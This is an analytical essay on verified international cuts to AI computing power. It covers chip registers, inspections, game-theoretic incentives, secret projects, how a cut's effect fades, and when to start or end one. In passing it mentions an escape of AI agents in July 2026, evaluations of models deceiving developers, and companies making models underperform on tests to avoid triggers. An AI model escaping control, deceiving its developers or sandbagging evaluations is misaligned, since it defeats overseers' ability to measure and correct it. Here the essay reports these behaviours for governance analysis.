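None of this would let anyone stop a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet by the bill's supporters, quotes a clause confirming that the law does not require a kill switch. It also quotes Nvidia's position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Buterin's component would need a separate law, and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, would probably oppose it.

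### Finding the chips

Buterin also mentions a simpler approach, in which governments register AI hardware and verify its location. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the special memory AI chips need. China's growing chip industry would add factories to watch.

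Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and that production stop at any factory inspectors can't monitor. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent such inspections. Taiwan has not joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

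Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip an identity number and recording every change of owner. Cloud companies would check who was renting large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers. Governments could also limit how many chips each manufacturer made, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does with controlled medicines. But a production limit, like a ban on new data centres, would leave existing chips running.

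Those existing chips are harder to find. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls. Transformer reported in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the agency enforcing the controls has found smuggling almost impossible to stop because it has so few resources.

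The MIRI draft would give countries 120 days to find every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). They would have to place these chips in declared sites and register their type, number and location. They would then have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

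The limit of 16 follows from the draft's rules on training. Training that uses more than 10²² calculations would need approval, and training that uses more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. (DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ for V3, its leading model at the end of 2024.) At a realistic pace, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so:

time to reach 10²² = 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

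Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or two years. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to train a banned one.

A 90 per cent cut would need a less thorough search, because it could leave a tenth of the world's computing running. Scher and colleagues think that sites with over 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000. Groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft suggests that countries could start with the largest sites, declaring those with over 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with over 10,000 in the next thirty. A government that needed to act quickly could turn off much of the world's AI computing while the search for smaller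 sites continued.

### Checking what the chips do

The simplest check is whether a data centre is off, because an idle one uses little electricity and gives off little heat. The MIRI draft would require owners to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. Governments could apply the same procedure to nine-tenths of all registered chips.

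They could also let companies run models for users but not train them. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when running one, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between them. The draft would add cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Data-centre operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check whether the results matched.

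Much of this technology is still in its early stages. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an August 2026 article by a developer of such tools, describes researchers building pilot systems to prove claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference". Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that slow connections are becoming a weaker safeguard because newer training methods need much less communication between chips.

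A bigger problem is that inference now contributes to AI research. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Now a company that stopped training could still use its best model to develop better algorithms, so inspectors would need to know who was using each model and what for.

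*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes checking compliance through "whole-lab inspection". The US and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records, and the inspectors could use AI to search them.

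This would make more detailed rules possible. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that used the most computing were capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without human supervision, or allow safety training while stopping training in other skills. They would look for secret projects elsewhere by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing that companies declared, then checking satellite images and electricity use.

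Choussat and Khoja say that none of this requires new technology. Al Ramiah and colleagues disagree, arguing that a system of hardware controls, tracking and regulation may collapse if any one of them is missing. That seems too pessimistic for a brief cut, since inspectors don't need special chips to confirm that a large data centre is off. Their argument is more persuasive for a long restriction, when thousands of sites would need watching for years.

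Whole-lab inspection would also reveal companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would make little difference because AI companies already leak secrets through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. But in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, expects national security officials to find it very hard to share their most valuable AI methods with a rival. The leading country would give up much of its advantage, and any secret project that learned the methods would advance faster.

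Carlsmith is probably right about how officials would react, even if Choussat and Khoja are right about the leaks. A government that knows its secrets may be stolen still has reasons not to hand them over. A plain cut is easier to negotiate in this respect, because inspectors can confirm that machines are off without reading anybody's code. Allowing safety research to continue during the cut would bring the problem back, since somebody would have to check that it really was safety research.

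### Comparing the methods

| | Weekly-signature chip | Registered data centres | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Several years | Weeks for the largest sites, about four months for the full register | Probably months, once governments agree |
| Time to take effect | Up to a week | As soon as operators obey an order | As soon as companies obey an order |
| Coverage | Hardware with the component | Every large cluster that inspectors find | Known AI companies and their data centres |
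| How it ends | All three bodies sign again | Owners turn the machines back on | Companies resume the banned work |
| Military exemptions | Hard to grant | Easy to grant | Easy to grant |

The chip's great advantage is that it resists exemptions. Under a shutdown that relies on law alone, armed forces could begin to gain exemptions. The MIRI draft, for example, would give inspectors less access to sensitive military sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Scher and colleagues included this to make the agreement easier to accept, but they admit that other countries might see it as unfair.

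The chip could stop an army only if the army's machines contained it, which Buterin would check with random inspections. His scheme therefore also needs inspectors with access to military hardware, although they would have less to look for.

A weekly permit is also too slow for fighting a runaway AI, which was one of Buterin's aims. After the bodies decided to stop signing, the machines would run for another three and a half days on average, whereas an order to the operators of the largest data centres could take effect within hours. A daily permit would be faster, but lost internet connections and late signatures would cause more shutdowns.

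A cut that relies on inspectors is easier to break. A government could expel them and turn its machines back on the same day. Under Buterin's scheme, it would also have to bypass the component. Carlsmith thinks threats of cyberattacks or military strikes may be needed to deter this, and that countries might even agree to build data centres where their rivals could destroy them. Such threats could themselves start a war.

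Governments should start with the register, because every method depends on it. Engineers can't fit a component to chips they haven't found, and inspectors can't tell whether compute has fallen by 90 per cent without knowing the original total. The register would take months rather than years to build, and it would help enforce export controls even if no cut happened.

### Why rivals might join

The usual objection is that the United States and China would both cheat on a cut because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by racing ahead whatever the other did. Carlsmith argues that a race to build superintelligence might not be a prisoner's dilemma if it could kill everyone.

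In his example, a country believes the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it rushes ahead and builds superintelligence, and 60 per cent if its rival builds it first. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent. The country would like to lead the world that follows, but it can do so only if humanity survives.

To see what the country should do, suppose it values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.4, a shared world at 0.7 and extinction at zero. Its expected result is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the world that survives. Suppose also that if both sides rush, each has an even chance of winning.

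| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.33 |

The country does better by rushing if the rival rushes (0.33 against 0.16) and by holding back if the rival holds back (0.63 against 0.50). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would do better by rushing whatever the rival did.

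The difference affects how good verification has to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would cheat even if it were certain that its rival was keeping the agreement, so only penalties could stop it. In the stag hunt above, the country should hold back if it is more than about 57 per cent sure that its rival is doing the same. Imperfect inspections can provide that much confidence. Suspicion can also cause the race that each side fears, because a government that assumes its rival will cheat has reason to cheat first.

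Carlsmith adds that holding back could be better even when the rival rushes, if both sides might build superintelligence and either system could cause extinction. If the two risks were independent, humanity's chance of surviving both would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With an even chance of leading the world afterwards, the country's expected result from rushing would fall to 0.14, slightly worse than the 0.16 from holding back.

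### Leaders who doubt the danger

All these results depend on what leaders believe. A president who thinks the risk of extinction is 1 per cent would value rushing alone at 0.99 and shared restraint at about 0.70, and would rush whatever the rival did. An even race would be worth about 0.69, almost as much as shared restraint, so any benefit from getting advanced AI sooner would make the race more attractive. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a president might not want an agreement even if everyone else was certain to keep it. Better inspections would not help, because the president is not worried about cheating.

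Suppose that shared restraint always cuts the risk to a fifth of what it would be with rushing, as in Carlsmith's example. With the values used above, a leader who expects the rival to hold back should do the same only if the risk from rushing is fairly high, above about 35 per cent. If the leader values a shared world at 0.9, nearly as much as a dominant position, the threshold falls to about 12 per cent. So leaders who disagree about the risk may still agree to hold back if they become less afraid of sharing power.

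Other dangers could change their minds. Choussat and Khoja point to mass unemployment, terrorists with AI-designed weapons and the risk of a race turning into a war, all of which would threaten both countries. Carlsmith notes that a government that doubts AI could escape human control might still accept limits to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. The MIRI draft offers a more immediate incentive. Members could keep buying AI chips and running existing models under supervision, while countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy the chips.

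Governments can prepare before their leaders agree about the danger. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. If a serious accident later persuaded both governments that the risk was high, they would not have to spend the first months working out how to count each other's chips.

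## Why would the effect of a cut fade?

A cut holds AI back only until developers can make up for the missing chips. Better software makes the remaining chips more productive every month. Secret projects may also use chips that inspectors missed, and the governments that agreed to the cut may stop enforcing it.

### Laptops and supercomputers

Buterin estimated in *d/acc* that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do now. Five years is too long an estimate for running AI models and probably too short for training them.

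Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Some of that fall comes from better chips and market forces, so costs would probably fall more slowly during a cut.

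Buterin's scheme does not restrict home computers, so about a year after a cut began, people at home might be able to run models as capable as those that had alarmed governments, if somebody had trained small enough versions.

Training those versions still takes a data centre. If the best model today took 100,000 H100s three months to train, a single H100 would need 25,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, one H100 could do the job in a year after about 5.7 years of software progress. A laptop is slower, so it would take longer.

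Even 5.7 years is probably too short, because software improved that fast while developers were using more and more compute, and many of the best ideas save little compute at small scale. If efficiency on small hardware doubles only every 13 months, as in the fixed-compute estimate that Forethought discusses, it would take nearly 16 years before a single H100 is enough.

But governments would have to worry about small clusters long before laptops. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, less than two years of progress would let 1,000 H100s repeat the same training in a year. After about three years of progress, 100 H100s could do it, and a cluster that small would be quite difficult to find.

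### How soon the remaining chips catch up

The same reasoning shows how long the legal chips would take to make up for the ones switched off. If compute falls by a factor of k and software efficiency rises by a factor of g each year:

years to catch up = ln k ÷ ln g

"Catching up" means that the remaining chips can train as good a model in a month as all the chips could when the cut began. If efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, catching up takes about 1.8 years with a tenth of the world's compute left and about 3.7 years with a hundredth left. At Epoch's sixfold rate, it takes 1.3 and 2.6 years.

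These waits are too short, because researchers with fewer chips would also improve software more slowly. The AI Futures Project's surveys suggest that a tenfold cut in experiments slows research by a factor of about 2.5. Some economists assume that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so a tenfold cut would slow it by a factor of about 3.2. The next table multiplies the waits by these factors, applying them twice for a hundredfold cut.

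| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Compute left | Software not slowed | Slowed 2.5 times per tenfold cut | Slowed 3.2 times per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 10% | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 3.5 times | 1% | 3.7 years | 23 years | 37 years |
| 6 times | 10% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 4.1 years |
| 6 times | 1% | 2.6 years | 16 years | 26 years |

The correction matters far more for a deep cut. After a hundredfold cut, researchers have to make up two factors of ten, instead of one after a tenfold cut, and they also progress more slowly.

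The waits grow longer still if ideas also get harder to find. If each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and research effort stays at its reduced level, the 4.6 years in the first row become about 18. Research effort would probably rise, though, because better AI would help with it. So if the old pace of progress was 3.5 times a year, the wait for a tenfold cut should be between 4.6 and about 18 years.

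On the 4.6-year estimate, software would become 2.7 times as efficient during a two-year cut. By the end of the cut, the remaining tenth of the chips would do the work of about 27 per cent of the old total, or about 42 per cent with the sixfold rate. The delay estimates based on the slowdown factor already allow for a partial recovery like this, so there is no need to subtract it again.

Fixed legal limits weaken in the same way. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty leaves unregistered would need two years to complete a training run large enough to be illegal. If software efficiency grew 3.5-fold each year, two years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits just to keep banning models of the same capability.

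### Faster progress in 2026

All these waits assume that software improves about as fast as it did before 2026. OpenAI's recent data suggest that it may now be improving much faster.

The data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants AI companies to use pretraining loss as a common measure for pacing. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss is a model's error in predicting unseen text. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same sample of its own code.

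Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation.

If the new rate lasts, each year will bring as much improvement as seven years did before. Each further fall in loss usually requires a larger multiple of compute, so the growth of effective compute must have sped up at least as much as the fall in loss did. Suppose that software progress sped up sevenfold and that a cut still slowed it 2.5 times. The remaining tenth of the world's chips would then catch up in about eight months instead of 4.6 years, and a two-year cut would lose most of its effect in the first year.

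How much of the improvement came from software is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus thinks gains in compute efficiency, rather than more compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the effect of a cut would fade faster.

The improvement could also be a one-off, the result of OpenAI fixing its earlier trouble with pretraining. As evidence, gw points out that the break in the trend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the sevenfold rate won't last. But the improvement would also show how much progress a company can make in a few months with saved-up ideas and spare chips, which many companies would have when a cut ended.

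Other measures of AI show no such break. METR's researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer written reasoning, so a model that predicts text better may not be better at tasks to the same degree.

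Loss can also miss progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the company's corresponding curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. During a cut, developers could improve that stage while pretraining made no progress.

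The sevenfold rate is therefore a poor forecast for the next several years, but it makes a fade within months plausible enough to plan for. Governments could watch for a fade by tracking models' scores on many tests. In Epoch AI's simulations, this method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months. Detection would be harder during a cut, because developers would release fewer models to test.

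### Hidden chips

Secret projects would benefit from the same software progress, and nobody could tell them to stop. The AI Futures Project studied this danger for Plan A, its 2026 proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040.

The project estimates that the two governments could find about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write part of the plan. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries could audit.

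Plan A assumes that China would cheat as much as it could and use the missing 1.5 per cent for a secret military project. It calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

The catch-up formula gives a rough check on the figure of "more than a decade". A project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would have to become 67 times more efficient to match today's total. If it could copy new algorithms from elsewhere as fast as they appear today, with efficiency rising 3.5 times a year, that would take about 3.4 years. If it had to find its own algorithms at the slower pace possible with so few chips, it would take about 18 years. "More than a decade" is therefore believable only if the project can't learn much from outside.

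Plan A deals with this by restricting algorithms heavily while letting monitored data centres grow. A plain compute cut, by contrast, takes chips away from law-abiding companies but leaves their researchers free to publish, so a secret project could use any new ideas they publish.

Critics also doubt the 98.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI compute in China. Court cases and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Customer records are of limited use for finding these chips because smugglers hide the real customer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that even the size of China's total stock is still uncertain.

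If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States has nine times as many, as Parrack estimated, the smuggled chips make up around 3 per cent of the two countries' total. That is twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. China's government could declare the smuggled chips, but if it planned to cheat, it would start by hiding the chips that the United States couldn't count.

The problem of smuggled chips shrinks with time if the world's compute keeps growing. Plan A's agreement would begin in 2029, and if compute tripled every year until then, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would be about 0.1 per cent of the total. The AI Futures Project thinks that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's compute if it started a year before the deal and the United States enforced its rules competently. Competent enforcement seems a generous assumption,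 given the present scale of smuggling.

A small percentage can also be a very large number of chips. In Plan A, the median estimate for a secret project's stockpile is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds it. One critic on LessWrong compared this with a common estimate of the human brain's computing power and concluded that the stockpile could run millions of simulated brains. Nobody knows how to simulate a brain, so the comparison doesn't show that the project could build superintelligence quickly. But the hidden chips might be enough for someone who had the missing algorithms, so the decade of delay depends on how hard those algorithms are to find.

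A soft pause would probably face a more dangerous secret project than Plan A would. Plan A's agreement begins a year before AI can do all of a company's coding, and its designers consider secret projects much more worrying if an agreement starts later. Buterin would wait to start the soft pause until there were signs of catastrophe from AI close to superintelligence. By then, a secret project might have a stolen copy of a model that could do most of the research itself.

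Hidden compute equal to 1.5 per cent of the original total would add little to what was still running after a 90 per cent cut, but it would exceed all the legal compute left after a 99 per cent cut.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines and no search for chips could rule that out. He expects this within a few decades. The earlier calculation for 100 H100s suggests it could happen within several years if software kept improving sixfold a year.

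### How agreements break down

An agreement can also fail while all its inspections still work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates a 35 to 40 per cent chance that an international slowdown deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with each outcome accounting for about half of that. Lifland stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's designers put the risk of failure over ten years at about 48 per cent. Together, this and Lifland's five-year estimate imply that most of the danger comes in the first five years. If Lifland's risk were spread evenly over those five years, a two-year deal would have about a 17 per cent chance of failing before it ended.

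A 90 per cent cut could easily be more fragile than Plan A. Plan A lets AI improve for years under supervision, so companies and voters would have something to gain from keeping it, whereas under a cut they would lose services from the first day. Friedman thinks the figures are optimistic even for Plan A, which its designers give only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Friedman also argues that designers can't test a plan's politics by assuming that leaders have already changed their minds.

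Alexander's two precedents are the nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, succeeded START, and together the two lasted for decades. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010, according to PBS. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

*New START Expired* (Bunn, 2026) lists what the United States and Russia lost besides a limit on weapons, including on-site inspections, data exchanges, a joint commission for settling disputes and a ban on interfering with each other's remote monitoring. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear policy at Harvard, considers an American build-up likely but not yet inevitable. Kingston Reif, a former Pentagon official, warned that without the treaty's predictability each side might plan for the worst. The end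 of a compute agreement could have the same effect, because each government would lose its count of the other's chips just as those chips came back on.

The Iran nuclear deal failed much sooner. The United States withdrew in 2018, a little over two years after the deal took effect, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A new American president thought the terms were bad, so better verification would not have saved the deal.

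Neither case rules out a brief cut. New START operated for more than a decade before Russia suspended it, and even the Iran deal lasted about as long as the longest cut Buterin proposes. But both agreements limited weapons that the countries were not using. A compute cut would take away machines that earn money every day, so governments would face more pressure to end it early.

### Why cheating gets easier during a pause

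Politics can change at any time, but the temptation to cheat can also grow steadily and predictably. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other. Both pause AI capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research.

The model works in four steps:

1. **The follower needs time to catch up.** Suppose the leader keeps its promise and the follower cheats. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less to learn, so the follower slows down. It needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. This is how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research.
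2. **That time shrinks.** Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause and that research speed rises with its square root. A follower that starts cheating after a year has four times as much compute as one that cheats on the first day, so its own research runs twice as fast. It catches up in 8.6 months. After two years of pause it needs only 5.7, even though the gap between the countries' AI hasn't changed.
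3. **Faster cheating requires closer monitoring.** Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5. To keep the chance that high when there is less time, inspectors must find violations at a faster rate.
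4. **Monitoring costs money.** Neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost, that pays for enough monitoring only if cheating takes at least 6.9 months to succeed.

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to them.

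| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Unlike Carlsmith's stag hunt, Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat that the other side will start racing again deters each country from cheating.

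Two changes would make the agreement last longer. The first is for the follower to promise to do as much safety research as the leader, in a way inspectors could confirm. That would make cooperation safer and so worth more. Gan represents this by lowering the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent, and cooperation then holds until month 25.5. The second is to halve the cost of monitoring. Cooperation would then hold until month 31.8, without any promise about safety research.

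Combining the two would not extend the 31.8 months. At that point only 4.2 months of the pause remain, too few for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so cheaper monitoring alone would protect the agreement for as long as cheating could succeed. Doubling the cost of monitoring would prevent an agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its research after discovering a violation, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

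The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and says that no evidence guides some of them. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so the leader's threat to restart isn't believable.

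Gan's follower is also much weaker than China. It does its own research only as fast as it could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, whereas Parrack estimates that China has about 11 per cent as much compute as the United States. If research speed follows the square root of compute, China's research would run at about a third of the American speed. Gan's results for stronger followers imply that an agreement would then hold for between 2.5 and 8 months at the original monitoring cost. A rival with equal compute that also started six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper.

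Even successful cheating might gain a country less than these figures suggest. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because the country could use it to attack.

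Gan's finding that compute growth shortens cooperation is more reliable than the model's dates, and it suggests how to design a cut. The countries in Gan's model keep adding chips throughout the pause. When compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If governments stopped chip production during the cut, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay constant at more than 12 months, so a shrinking catch-up time would not weaken the agreement. Better software could still speed up cheating, and Gan doesn't model software separately from compute.

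A cut should also be easier to monitor than Gan's pause. In the pause, all the chips stay on, and inspectors have to tell safety research from forbidden work. In a cut, a country without hidden chips could cheat on a large scale only by switching on data centres that inspectors expected to be off. The idle chips would still be a temptation, though. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has criticised Plan A for letting so much restricted compute build up, calling it "dry tinder" that companies could quickly turn to AI research if the rules collapsed.

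Whatever the design, inspectors would need to work faster as time went on. An inspection system that took 10 months to discover cheating would be good enough on the first day of Gan's pause, when the follower would need 12 months to catch up. A year later it would be too slow, because a cheating follower would have been ahead for more than a month by the time the inspectors found out.

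## When should a cut begin and end, and what would it cost?

Buterin would start building the means to cut compute now but use it only when AI close to superintelligence showed signs of danger. Carlsmith also favours "building the brakes" early and applying them if stronger evidence of danger appears. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt that anyone knows how much automated research will speed AI up, but still think governments should prepare. It is harder to decide how long to wait before cutting compute.

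Scher and colleagues think waiting is a mistake. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will gain a dangerous ability, so developers could pass that point without noticing. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as what companies train. During the wait, chips also spread to more places, and governments may start building secret data centres.

The point about running models is weaker against a soft pause than against a ban on training, because a soft pause also takes away most of the chips that could run a dangerous model. But such a model could still run on the remaining chips.

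In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof makes the opposite complaint, that a short pause can easily come too early. The most useful time to prepare is a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for researchers to study the coming danger but not yet very dangerous, and a pause before then only delays the window's start.

Suppose the window opens in two years and would last one year at the ordinary pace. A two-year cut that slows AI sixfold allows four months of ordinary progress:

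- If the cut starts today, AI reaches the window 20 months late and still passes through it in 12 months.
- If the cut starts as the window opens, the first third of the window takes two years and the rest takes eight months. Researchers get 32 months in the window instead of 12.

The 20 months gained by an early cut would still help people strengthening defences or negotiating treaties, but would be much less useful to researchers who need to study more advanced AI.

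Nobody can predict when the window will come, so felipecalerof prefers adjustable limits on research compute that let AI move through it slowly. A full pause could still be better if harm comes suddenly or without good early signs. Scher and colleagues think harm from superintelligence would be roughly like that, so they and felipecalerof disagree largely about whether there will be warning of the danger.

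The AI Futures Project would start strict limits by the time AI can do all of a company's coding. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and some of them would start the limits now. They worry that a government that plans to wait might change its mind, or that AI could pass a more dangerous milestone while experts argued about whether it had reached this one.

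The length of a restriction should affect when it starts. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, so starting two years early would use up little of it. Buterin's cut would last two years at most, so if it started that early, it would be over by the time the window opened. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also warns that people might decide a pause that came too early had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it.

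But Buterin's starting point, the approach of superintelligence, is probably too late. For a two-year cut, automated coding is a better time to start. In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automated coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. If governments needed three months to notice the acceleration and four to register the chips, seven of those months would be gone before the full cut began. The cut would then allow four more months' worth of progress, leaving seven. If the register already existed, about 11 would be left.

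### What would trigger a cut, and who would decide?

Several measurements could show that an intelligence explosion was beginning. felipecalerof suggests tracking how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, what share of a company's compute goes to its own AI research, and how fast models improve on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. To detect other dangers, governments could test whether models deceive their developers or help people make weapons.

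Evidence of bad behaviour is harder to turn into a rule. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 sounds like the kind of evidence Buterin had in mind, but the models were not close to superintelligence and no government cut compute. A rule would have to set in advance how capable a model must be, and how badly it must behave, before an incident triggers a cut.

The AI Futures Project would give several independent risk assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work would cause a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The group's example is a limit of about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, that would add up to a risk of about 42 per cent that AI takes over irreversibly. The group thinks this might be the best the United States could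 do alone while staying ahead of China, but calls the limit "enormously high".

Assessors probably can't measure risk precisely enough to enforce such a limit. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five, and one with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times out of ten, so a single pass barely distinguishes them. But a very dangerous system would keep failing. Assessors might therefore be able to tell when an emergency cut is needed, even if they couldn't set the pace of research precisely.

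The judges would also face pressure from companies trying to persuade them that models were safe, and a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. Under Buterin's scheme, the judges would be the three bodies that sign the weekly permits.

Officials may also decide too slowly, so felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit-breakers that start restrictions when a measurement passes a threshold. Companies could try to avoid this by making their models do badly on the tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch them. A reasonable compromise would be a cut that starts automatically at the threshold and ends after a few weeks unless the judges confirm it. That would limit the harm from a false alarm without requiring governments to agree before the cut started.

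### What happens when the chips come back on?

If factories keep making chips during a cut, the idle stock grows. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute when the cut begins, the total triples every year, and only 10 units run during the cut. After two years the world has 900 units, and if governments let them all start on the same day, the compute in use rises 90-fold.

Software would also have become about 2.7 times as efficient, assuming, as before, that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year before the cut. Under the LessWrong model, these figures imply that on the day the cut ends, AI would be about 21 months behind where it would otherwise have been. What happens next depends on how governments release the chips.

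Suppose dangerous AI is then eight months away at the ordinary pace. The table compares three ways of ending the cut, assuming that software immediately starts improving at its old rate again.

| How the cut ends | Compute running on the first day | Time until dangerous AI | Delay remaining a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips at once, after factories kept working | 900 | Under 6 weeks | 8 months |
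| Chips return over a year, after factories kept working | 10 | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| All chips at once, after factories stopped | 100 | 6.4 months | 19 months |

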